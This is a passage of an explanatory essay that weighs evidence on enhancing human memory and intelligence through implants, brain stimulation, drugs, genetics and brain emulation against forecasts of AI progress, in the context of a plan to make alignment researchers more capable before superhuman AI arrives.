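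Today's trials enrol patients, so they can't show what an implant would add to a healthy brain. Kennedy, who proposed the hybrid of brain and computer, tried to find out some of this himself. In 2014 he paid surgeons in Belize to put electrodes into his own healthy brain so that he could record the cells that control speech. He woke up unable to talk and took some time to recover. He then recorded for a few weeks, until surgeons had to remove the equipment because the wound wouldn't close. The experiment gave him useful data about speech but no new ability.

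## Whether healthy minds can be made more capable

Kennedy used his electrodes only to record brain activity. To make a healthy mind more capable, researchers have to change how it works, and they have tried implants, drugs, training, and electric currents and magnetic pulses sent through the scalp. So far the gains in healthy people have mostly been small, and the most striking results with implants come from patients.

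### An artificial link in the hippocampus

The most ambitious memory implant is the memory chip that Berger works on with his colleague Dong Song and with Sam Deadwyler and Robert Hampson of Wake Forest. It imitates one step in the hippocampus, where an area called CA3 passes signals to an area called CA1. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes how the chip works in rats.

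The rat presses a lever on the left or the right. It then has to wait up to 30 seconds and poke its nose into a hole on the opposite wall. When both levers appear, it earns a drop of water by pressing the one it didn't press before. Sixteen fine wires in each hippocampus record the spikes, eight in CA3 and eight in CA1.

From these recordings, a program learns to predict CA1's spikes from CA3's. For one cell in each area, a simplified version calculates a drive

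*u*(*t*) = *k*₀ + Σ *k*₁(*i*) *x*(*t* − *i*) + Σ *k*₂(*i*, *j*) *x*(*t* − *i*) *x*(*t* − *j*)

where *x* is 1 if the CA3 cell fired at that moment and 0 if it didn't. The terms with *k*₁ weight each recent spike by how long ago it came. The terms with *k*₂ correct for pairs of spikes, because two in quick succession may have more or less effect than two far apart. If the drive passes a threshold, the model predicts a spike in CA1. The full model combines many CA3 cells.

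When a rat is going to choose correctly, CA1 usually produces a strong, distinctive pattern as the rat presses the first lever. The pattern is weak before errors. The device therefore reads the activity in CA3, calculates the strong pattern that should follow, and delivers it to CA1 as electrical pulses within about 50 milliseconds.

In one test, researchers chemically damaged the link between the two areas. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, rats with this damage chose correctly more than 90% of the time with the device and less than 50% without it, which is no better than guessing. The device also improved the scores of undamaged rats. The same pulses had no significant effect if they came three seconds late.

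The "donor" experiment used five recipient rats that knew the rule but had never had to wait more than about three seconds. Six experienced donor rats did the same trials at the same time in another box. When a donor's brain produced a strong pattern, the device sent it to the recipient, which then had to wait 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Recipients did significantly better with the donor's pattern than without it, but not as well as fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns and patterns from the recipient's own brain didn't help.

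This result is impressive, but "memory transfer" overstates it. The recipient had just pressed the lever itself, so the donor's signal only had to strengthen the recipient's own memory of "left" or "right".

### The device in people

Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first human test in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). The participants had severe epilepsy, and their doctors had already put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. There were eight participants, according to Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018). Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from four or five. The researchers fitted the model to recordings from correct trials and then stimulated CA1 while the patient studied new images.

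Stimulation improved performance by 37% on this task and by 35% on a harder test, in which patients tried to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later. These percentages are relative to the patients' baseline, so a rise from 50% to 68.5% of answers correct would count as a 37% improvement. Hampson's team also tried random patterns of pulses, which left scores the same or lowered them, so the improvement seems to depend on the pattern and not only on stimulating the hippocampus.

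The team later looked at whether the benefit depends on how good a patient's memory already is. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool, 24 of whom had received stimulation. Some received patterns from the original model, and others fixed patterns meant to represent a kind of picture, such as an animal or a tool. The table shows how often patients recognised a picture at least 15 minutes later.

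| Patients' memory before the study | No stimulation | Matching pattern | Random or mismatched pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired (12 patients) | 61.9% | 75.5% | 56.4% |
| Normal (12 patients) | 76.1% | 83.0% | 75.9% |

The relative gain was 22% for patients with impaired memory and 9% for those with normal memory. This difference is partly because people who already do well have less room to improve. Stimulation removed about 36% of the errors in the impaired group and 29% in the normal group, a much smaller gap. The device may therefore help people with normal memory too.

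Roeder and colleagues left out buildings, one of the five kinds of picture, because the fixed patterns always made memory for them worse. They argued that the category was badly designed, since it mixed houses with bridges and arenas. They may be right, but leaving out results that show harm makes the average look better than it should.

A fuller report on the fixed patterns, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, is less encouraging. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested 14 patients on all five kinds of picture, which gave 67 usable combinations of patient and category. With the matching pattern, memory improved significantly in 9 combinations and got worse in 5. With a pattern for the wrong category, it improved in 7 and got worse in 9. If stimulation did nothing, about three of the 67 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, so it probably had an effect, but often not the one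 the researchers intended.

All nine improvements with the matching pattern were in patients with impaired memory. None of the seven patients with intact memory improved in any category. But each patient did only six or seven matching trials per category, and Roeder and colleagues put their chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination at about 10%. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a benefit in healthy people, and only slightly more reason to rule one out.

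### Catching the brain at a bad moment

Another approach stimulates the brain when a memory is likely to fail, rather than trying to write a code. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, gave 25 epilepsy patients lists of 12 words to learn. Over at least three sessions, they trained a program to distinguish brain activity that preceded remembering from activity that preceded forgetting. As patients studied words in later sessions, the program estimated their chance of remembering each one and triggered half a second of stimulation if it was below 50%.

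The program predicted recall weakly. Given one word a patient later recalled and one the patient forgot, it would rank them correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, still raised the chance of recalling a word by about 15% compared with words studied in similarly poor states on lists without stimulation. Stimulating other areas gave no significant benefit.

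Patients in this group had recalled about 26% of words in the earlier sessions, so a 15% relative gain is about four percentage points. The program stimulated about half the words on a list, so a patient would remember roughly one extra word for every four lists, plus some benefit to words next to the stimulated ones. That might matter to someone with a failing memory if it also worked for appointments and faces, but it is far from Kennedy's "total and instant memory".

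Later studies suggest that the exact position of the electrodes matters. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* followed 47 patients and found that stimulating the lateral temporal cortex improved memory when the electrodes were near the white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* reports another significant gain from stimulation timed to poor memory states, and notes that the benefit at this site depends critically on the timing.

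Stimulating the hippocampus without a model of its activity has given contradictory results. *Direct Stimulation of Human Hippocampus During Verbal Associative Encoding Enhances Subsequent Memory Recollection* (Jun, Kim and Chung, 2019) found that stimulation helped surgical patients remember pairs of words, but other teams have found that it made memory worse. *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?* (Mohan and Jacobs, 2024) recommends customizing the stimulation for each patient. A more recent review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

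The patients in these implant experiments all had electrodes in place already. This was the only ethical way to begin, but it limits what anyone can conclude. Doctors placed the electrodes where they hoped to find seizures, which may not be the best places for improving memory. Many patients had impaired memories, and even those who scored normally on memory tests may still have had a hippocampus affected by seizures or drugs.

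The experiments were also short. In the study of 25 patients, the researchers recorded two days after the operation and stimulated the day before surgeons removed the electrodes. No patient took a memory prosthesis home, so the experiments can't show whether the benefit would last for months, or whether better memory for pictures on a screen would help with everyday tasks such as finding a parked car.

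### Currents and magnets

Healthy people can take part in experiments that don't require surgery. The cheapest method is transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), the weak current through the scalp that Clark favoured. It makes the nerve cells underneath slightly more or less likely to fire.

Lebedev and colleagues summarize five problems with this research that Jared Horvath and colleagues described in 2014. People respond differently to the same current, and the same person may respond differently from day to day. Hair and electrode attachment affect how much current gets through. Muscle or mental activity can interfere with the effect. Experiments also need a convincing sham treatment. The current can make the skin tingle, so volunteers who feel nothing may guess they are in the control group and try less hard.

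Horvath's team then pooled the published results for single sessions in healthy people. In 2015 they reported 59 analyses of different mental tasks, and none showed a significant effect. Critics replied that the team had excluded too many studies and that most of the analyses were too small to detect a modest benefit. Both sides could be right, since a method that helps some people slightly and others not at all would produce results like these.

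There is better evidence that magnetic stimulation (TMS) improves memory. A coil on the scalp activates cells near the surface of the brain but can't directly reach the hippocampus, which is much deeper, so researchers aim at a connected region near the back of the head. Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory*, pooled studies of this method in healthy people and patients. They found that it reliably improved episodic memory (memory for particular events) but not other mental abilities.

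This selectivity makes the finding more believable. If volunteers had done better only because they were excited or expected to improve, they would probably have done better at other tasks too. It also means the method doesn't make people generally more intelligent. Riddle (2026) explains in *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation* that repeated sessions over days or weeks can produce lasting changes, and he is mainly interested in treating people whose memory is failing.

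In one of the more careful experiments on learning, published in *PLOS Biology* in 2025, George Zacharopoulos, Roi Cohen Kadosh and colleagues gave 72 healthy adults five days of mathematical training. Some received a weak, randomly varying current over the front of the brain, others received it further back, and the rest had sham stimulation. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who was getting the real current.

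Stimulation at the front of the brain helped people learn to calculate if they had started with weak connections between the frontal and parietal areas that mathematics relies on. The current seems to have helped people who were likely to struggle, which could be very useful in schools. This fits the earlier experiment on the world champion in mental calculation, who gained nothing from stimulation. But the finding depends on differences among the roughly two dozen people in each group and needs to be repeated.

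### Smart drugs

Students who want to think better usually take a drug. The prescription drugs in this debate include modafinil, which doctors give to people with narcolepsy, and methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin for attention disorders. Jangwan, Ashraf and colleagues (2022), in *Brain augmentation and neuroscience technologies*, write that these drugs often benefit healthy people far less than theoretical debates assume. They consider the evidence for caffeine and glucose better.

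In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who weren't short of sleep. Modafinil raised performance by an average of 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no reliable effect. A person at the 50th percentile would move to about the 55th with modafinil and the 58th with methylphenidate. The largest benefit was from methylphenidate on recall, where a gain of 0.43 standard deviations would move the same person to roughly the 67th percentile.

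An improvement like that could be useful before an exam, but the studies measured the effects of single doses in a laboratory, and some students take these drugs for months. Most of the tests were also much simpler than writing an essay or planning a project.

In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues used a task closer to real work. They gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo on different days, without telling them which was which. The volunteers then solved knapsack problems, in which the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms, and the items are a 6-kilogram lamp worth 66 dollars and two 5-kilogram clocks worth 50 dollars each. The lamp is worth more per kilogram, but it leaves no room for a clock, so the best choice is the two clocks, worth 100 dollars together. With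 a dozen items, there are thousands of possible combinations.

The drugs made people spend longer on each problem and move more items in and out of the knapsack, but their moves were less productive, and the value they packed fell slightly. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Bowman's team thought the drugs increased motivation while making the search more random. This was one experiment with one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't disprove the small benefits Roberts found, but it is a good reason not to assume that better attention on a simple test will carry over to difficult thinking.

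### When a higher score means higher intelligence

The psychologist Richard Haier argued in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that even a large improvement on a test might not be an increase in intelligence. The article is one of the most viewed in the Frontiers collection.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence, or *g*. No instrument measures *g* directly. A test score reflects *g*, but also skill at that kind of puzzle, practice, sleep, effort and luck. If somebody takes a test with a fever and scores ten points higher a week later, the first score was probably too low.

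Luck alone can change a test score considerably. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a test has a reliability of 0.90, the typical error in one score is 15 × √(1 − 0.90), or about 4.7 points. The typical error in the difference between two scores is √2 times that, or about 6.7 points. A person who scores 100 before taking a pill and 106 afterwards may therefore not have changed.

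Researchers can reduce this error by testing more people. With 100 volunteers, the error in the average change falls to about 0.7 points. But a large sample can't remove the effect of practice. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who trained on a difficult memory game improved on a test of reasoning. They had to track a series of squares and letters and notice when one matched an item several steps back. The comparison group had no training. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues compared the same kind of game with a placebo game and gave everyone 17 tests of mental ability. People who trained on the memory game got much better at it but gained no advantage on the tests.

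Haier also points out that IQ has no true unit. A height of 180 centimetres is twice a height of 90, but an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 70. IQ is a ranking, and someone who scores 115 has done better than about 84% of people. This makes it hard to say how much an enhancement has raised intelligence, though researchers could still detect an improvement if people rose in the ranking on many unrelated tests and stayed there.

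Lebedev and colleagues report that Haier recommends a battery of tests instead of a single one. Almost none of the experiments on memory implants, stimulation or drugs were designed to meet that standard, and most of the researchers didn't claim to have raised intelligence. The "so far" in Haier's title reflects his hope that neuroscience will eventually find a way to raise it.

### Genes

Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in genetics than in any of these methods, and genes certainly affect intelligence. Companies already offer to rank embryos from in vitro fertilization by a score that sums the small effects of many genetic variants. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. In 2024 The Guardian reported that one company, Heliospect Genomics, was promising more than six. Better scores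 may justify larger estimates, but the gains are still predictions, because nobody has followed a group of selected children to adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations is 105 points, so he needs methods such as repeated selection in the laboratory or editing many genes at once, and nobody has produced a child by either. *The science of transhumanism* treats genome editing as a plausible way to direct human evolution. The best-known edited children, whose births the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018, had changes to a single gene involved in HIV infection. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most with tiny effects, and many of them also affect other traits, so making many edits could cause unforeseen harm.

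### Memory, tasks and intelligence

People hopeful about enhancement often argue from restoring a lost ability to improving a healthy one, and then to raising general intelligence. The evidence is weaker at the last step, though it does not decline evenly across the steps.

Restoring memory is a reasonable medical goal with promising early evidence. In rats, an artificial link can do the job of a damaged one. In a few dozen patients, well-timed or well-patterned stimulation has improved performance compared with no stimulation, and in some cases compared with random stimulation. The results vary too much from patient to patient to call this a treatment yet.

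It is much easier to show that healthy people can get better at one task, because people do so every day by practicing. In a 2017 study by Martin Dresler and colleagues, people spent half an hour a day for 40 days learning to imagine items placed along a familiar route, a technique that ancient orators used. Before the training they remembered about 26 words from a list of 72, and afterward they remembered about 62. No implant, electrical current or drug discussed here has come close to that. For someone who wants a better memory for lists, this training is probably the thing to try first, though it won't improve unrelated skills such as physics.

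The best evidence for improving general intelligence comes from schools. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people in 2018 and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. Haier's question remains open even here, since education may improve particular skills and not whatever the tests have in common. Preventing lead poisoning and iodine deficiency also protects children's intelligence, but that is closer to restoring an ability than to exceeding it.

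No drug or device has yet passed Haier's test in healthy adults. This is a serious obstacle to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, because they want researchers with better judgement about a problem nobody has solved, and a better memory for words or pictures would be a poor substitute.

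## Whether enhanced people or superhuman AI would come first

Enhanced people can't protect anyone from superhuman AI that arrives before they do. Kennedy's hybrid has to exist before machines overtake humans, and the enhanced researchers Yudkowsky and Soares hope for would need years to work before anyone builds a superintelligence. Researchers have tracked how fast each technology improves, but no single scale measures both.

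### Recording more neurons

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found a similar but slower trend in neuroscience. In 56 studies from five decades, beginning with the single electrodes of the 1950s, the largest number of neurons recorded at once doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected physiologists to record around 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, by 2026.

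That forecast has largely held, as Musacchio explains in *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026). Laboratories now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons in animals, often with Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with thousands of recording sites.

The pace may also have increased. Stevenson later shortened his estimate of the doubling time to six years, according to xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to find more studies and fitted a trend to those since 1990. This gave a doubling time of 5.2 years for electrodes and 1.6 years for imaging, in which researchers make neurons glow when active and film them through a microscope.

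Researchers have already used imaging to record nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse. But the zebrafish larva is transparent, and in an opaque brain the usual microscopes reach only about a millimetre deep. The fluorescent signal is also too slow to show each spike. An implant for people therefore can't simply follow the faster trend in imaging.

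Even on the fast trends, recording every neuron in a human brain is a long way off. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so going from recording 1,000 to recording all of them takes a little over 26 doublings, or about 137 years at 5.2 years each. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), by Anne Urai and colleagues, confirms the exponential growth but describes recording a sizable fraction of a mammal's brain as still "orders of magnitudes away".

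The number of electrodes in human brain implants has grown at about the same rate as electrode recordings in general. The first BrainGate participant received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received Neuralink's 1,024 in January 2024. That is 3.4 doublings in just under twenty years, or one every 5.7 years. Companies may now speed this up. Musk promised a version with three times the capability for the end of 2026. If it had three times the electrodes, the doubling time since Arbaugh's implant would be less than two years.

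### Longer tasks for AI

METR measures an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, based on estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The AI itself may need only minutes to do a task that takes a person hours. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

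Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every six and a half months, and since 2024, every 89 days. METR's March 2026 correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is only about a third of one doubling. Other estimates from 2026 put the doubling time a little longer. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gives "roughly every four months", and the UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives 4.2 months for a stricter horizon at which the AI succeeds 80% of the time.

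METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the newest systems, at "at least 16 hours", but it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, METR would need many tasks that take people days or weeks, and these are expensive to collect. Its data therefore can't show whether the four-month trend continued through the summer of 2026.

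By another measure, AI progress doesn't seem to have slowed. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about the same yearly gain as before.

Long test tasks are also tidier than real research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An AI with a 12-hour horizon can therefore still be a poor substitute for a scientist on real research of that length.

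### Ten doublings

Going from 1,024 electrodes to about a million takes ten doublings, because 1,024 × 2¹⁰ = 1,048,576. The table shows how long that takes at each rate.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded, Stevenson and Kording's trend (rounded) | 7 years | 70 years |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, Mineault and colleagues' trend | 5.2 years | 52 years |
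| Neurons imaged in animals | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| Electrodes in an implant, on a very optimistic assumption | 1 year | 10 years |
| AI time horizon, since 2019 | about 6.5 months | about 5½ years |
| AI time horizon, 2026 estimates | 4 months | 40 months |
| AI time horizon, METR's figure since 2024 | 89 days | 29 months |

If AI's horizon doubles every four months, an implant industry that doubled its electrodes every year would still take three times as long per doubling. Ten doublings would take an AI's horizon from 16 hours to 16,384 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

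But the table compares how quickly two groups of engineers are improving their products. It can't show that AI improves twenty times as fast as people do, because one scale is in electrodes and the other is in working time.

More channels would also not make a person more intelligent, because electrodes only carry signals and the brain stays the same. Extra channels may add little even to the reading of those signals. Stevenson and Kording tested how well a model could predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of the others. Musacchio reports that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so every doubling added about the same amount. If going from one neuron to 1,024 raised the score by 20 points, to use an invented figure, going from 1,024 to a million would add only another 20, although it takes a thousand times as many neurons. Stevenson and Kording expected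 even this gain to level off once researchers had recorded most of the cells that matter.

Despite that result, a million electrodes might let engineers read something that a thousand can't detect, such as the mental images that Musk hopes to transmit. But a thousandfold increase in electrodes wouldn't necessarily produce anything like a thousandfold increase in ability. AI's doublings are more directly connected to ability because METR counts finished tasks.

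Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially, while a brain–machine interface can raise a person's ability only up to a ceiling, because the person's own brain must still process any decision that is truly the person's own. Under those assumptions, AI matches an unaided person first and a person with the interface later. If an implant multiplies a person's ability by *m*, AI's ability must double log₂ *m* more times to match it. If AI's ability doubled every four months, an implant that made someone twice as able would delay this by four months, and one that made someone a thousand times as able would delay it by about forty months.

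Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone can't keep up with AI, and that people would have to add organoids, lumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. This conclusion depends on his assumption, for which he has no data, that organoids can add processing capacity without limit. Even without that assumption, his curves show that a single improvement to people, however large, only delays the moment when a steadily improving AI passes them.

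### Trials, surgery and approval

A company can release a new AI model to millions of people in a day, but an implant company has to run trials, satisfy regulators and operate on people one at a time. Better electrodes alone don't make any of these steps faster.

Trials take especially long for healthy people, who should accept only a very small risk. Statisticians estimate that if none of *n* participants suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Neuralink says its device has seriously harmed none of its 30 or so participants. Even if that is right, the risk of serious harm could be as high as about one in ten. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 participants with no serious harm, and it has recruited about one a month since January 2024. A larger company could recruit much faster, but it would still have to wait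 for harms that take years to appear, such as scarring around the electrodes.

Approval comes in stages too. Neuralink's pivotal trial is for patients, and its success would not show that the benefits outweigh the risks for someone who can already talk and type. A regulator would probably want separate trials in healthy people, and would need to decide what counts as a benefit when there is no disease to treat. Neuralink hopes to reach healthy people by 2030, which leaves very little time for those trials and that decision.

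Once an implant is approved, surgery limits how quickly it can spread. Surgeons have fitted more than a million cochlear implants over about four decades. Robots may help, as Musk expects. If one robot did five operations a day on 250 days a year, 800 robots could fit a million people in a year. The robots would also have to operate again whenever an implant became too outdated, whereas the owner of an AI system only has to install a new version.

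Genetic enhancement involves a different delay, because an embryo chosen today would take more than twenty years to become an adult researcher. Editing genes in adult brains would avoid that delay, but nobody has made a healthy person more intelligent that way.

### What the forecasts leave time for

People who work at AI companies tend to give the earliest dates. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that, if the trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave about a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *Research acceleration* (2026). People at these companies know the technology firsthand, but they also have a reason to impress investors.

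As of July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later median forecasts for artificial general intelligence, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The institute also set a high bar, requiring the AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

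The next table sets three of these dates beside the human side of the race. It starts from 1,024 electrodes in 2024.

| AI date | Source | Electrodes, doubling every 5.2 years | Electrodes, doubling every year | Age of a child born in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | about 1,700 | about 16,000 | newborn |
| 2032 | Metaculus | about 3,000 | about 260,000 | 4 |
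| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | about 33,000 | about 70 billion | 22 |

(Seventy billion electrodes would be nearly one for every neuron in the brain, so yearly doubling surely can't last until 2050.)

If the forecasters who expect superhuman AI soonest are right, enhancement will come too late to matter. In 2028 Neuralink may not have finished its pivotal trial, and alignment researchers will still have unenhanced brains. Little would change if superhuman AI arrived in 2032 instead. Some patients will have much better implants by then, but a healthy person's best options will probably still be training and education.

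The slow forecasts leave time for enhancement. By 2050, children whose parents selected their embryos in the late 2020s could be starting careers, and companies could have run two or three generations of trials. But the methods would also have to work, and the present evidence that they raise general intelligence in healthy adults is poor. The forecasts may also be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

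Another way to get the time is to halt AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan depends on a halt, and the table shows why. To give a newborn time to become a researcher, a halt beginning in 2028 would have to last until about 2050, and every country able to train large models would have to keep to it. The companies' own pauses have been far shorter. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it suspended one kind of training for two weeks in August.

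All these dates are for AI that matches people or does research, and superintelligence could take longer. If AI stalled for decades after matching most professionals, enhanced people might still arrive before AI that could overpower them. But the AI that matched professionals could also speed up AI research, so counting on a stall would be risky.

AI might also speed up enhancement. It already improves the decoders in brain implants, and it could help design proteins or analyze trial results. It would speed up work done on computers the most, but would not make wounds heal or children grow any faster. If developing the enhancement requires very capable AI, that AI would come before the enhanced people.

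### Does brain research help to build AI?

So far, the two technologies have seemed to compete without affecting each other's progress. But brain research could also advance AI, in which case people who fund it to keep ahead of machines might be defeating their own purpose.

Optimists about brain-inspired computing hoped that brain research would advance computing. *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017) notes that artificial neural networks became useful once there was enough computing power and data to train them. Knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially too, and the American BRAIN Initiative was aiming to record a million neurons at once in awake animals. Combining this knowledge with greater computing power and more data might produce new kinds of algorithm modelled on real neural circuits, which vary far more from region to region than artificial ones do. Computing could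 then keep improving after Moore's law ran out.

Other researchers copy the brain in hardware. Neuromorphic chips contain circuits that send spikes to each other and otherwise stay idle, which can save a great deal of energy. The Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, opened its neuromorphic machines to users without experience of complex hardware, according to the Danish Board of Technology's *The future of robotics, brains and ICT*.

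Since 2017, however, AI has improved mostly by other means. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, sorts twenty major innovations by how much they drew on neuroscience. Two drew on it heavily: the original idea of a neural network, and the convolutional networks that recognise images, whose design goes back to studies of the visual cortex. Five have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other thirteen have no significant connection, including backpropagation, the standard training procedure, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

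The post's central estimate is that neuroscience contributes about 3% of current AI progress, with a range from 1% to 10%. It calculates that 100 million dollars for brain emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Since 7% of 3% is 0.21%, the money would bring advanced AI closer by less than a day for each year left until it arrives.

These are rough guesses. The author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote most of the appendix containing them, and somebody else could easily have chosen a different list of innovations. The author also considers the possibility that progress may depend on rare discoveries. If there is a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea that saves AI researchers five years, the expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%. Still, the general picture is convincing. Companies have spent hundreds of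 billions of dollars on AI but have not bought up neuroscience laboratories. They presumably would have if they expected the next breakthrough to come from neuroscience.

### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would be a much more direct route from brain research to AI. A person's brain running on a computer would be an artificial general intelligence from the start, and its owner could copy it. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 technical roadmap explained that engineers would have to scan a brain in enough detail, turn the scan into a working model, and build a computer able to run it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) credits them with estimating about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064.

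A brain emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour inside the brain, not just imitate the behaviour. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if a friend asks about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the holiday or report that it couldn't.

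Researchers have made progress since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of brain activity now capture about a hundred times as much data. Scientists have also produced several complete connectomes, or wiring diagrams, of adult fruit flies. To make one, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The cost per neuron has fallen from about 16,500 dollars for the worm *C. elegans*, the first animal with a complete connectome, to about 100 dollars in recent work on larval zebrafish.

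At 100 dollars per neuron, a human connectome would cost 8.6 trillion dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the price will fall to about one dollar per neuron by 2030, or about 86 billion dollars in total. Much of the cost is proofreading. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that photographing a mouse brain would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and human proofreading another 7 to 21 billion. AI is steadily taking over the proofreading, so progress in AI clearly helps this part of brain research.

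Scientists have had the connectome, or neural wiring diagram, of the worm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades. The worm has only about 300 neurons, yet the best model of the whole animal reproduces just some of its movements and can't learn. A connectome shows which cells connect, but little about how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change with experience. Researchers need recordings to measure these effects, and nobody has yet captured every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this shortage of data a more fundamental limitation than computing power.

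Their group expects that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. Schons, quoted in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, guesses at a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, with possible delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate of "a few decades" for a human emulation.

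By these dates, emulation would come after advanced AI in every forecast except the slowest. The LessWrong post argues that emulation would come later even if superhuman AI did the work. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. Researchers would then need to test the method on at least one mouse before destroying a human brain to scan it. The post's very optimistic estimate for the total is about six months, though over a year seems more likely.

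The first emulations would also be slow and expensive. The post estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to store the state of 170 trillion connections, and would run at most about five times as fast as a person. At a central estimate of $40,000 per hour of running time, an hour of the emulation's thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. Uploading a team of safety researchers and running them very fast therefore looks impractical, unless someone can compress the emulation without changing the person.

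### A hazard on the way

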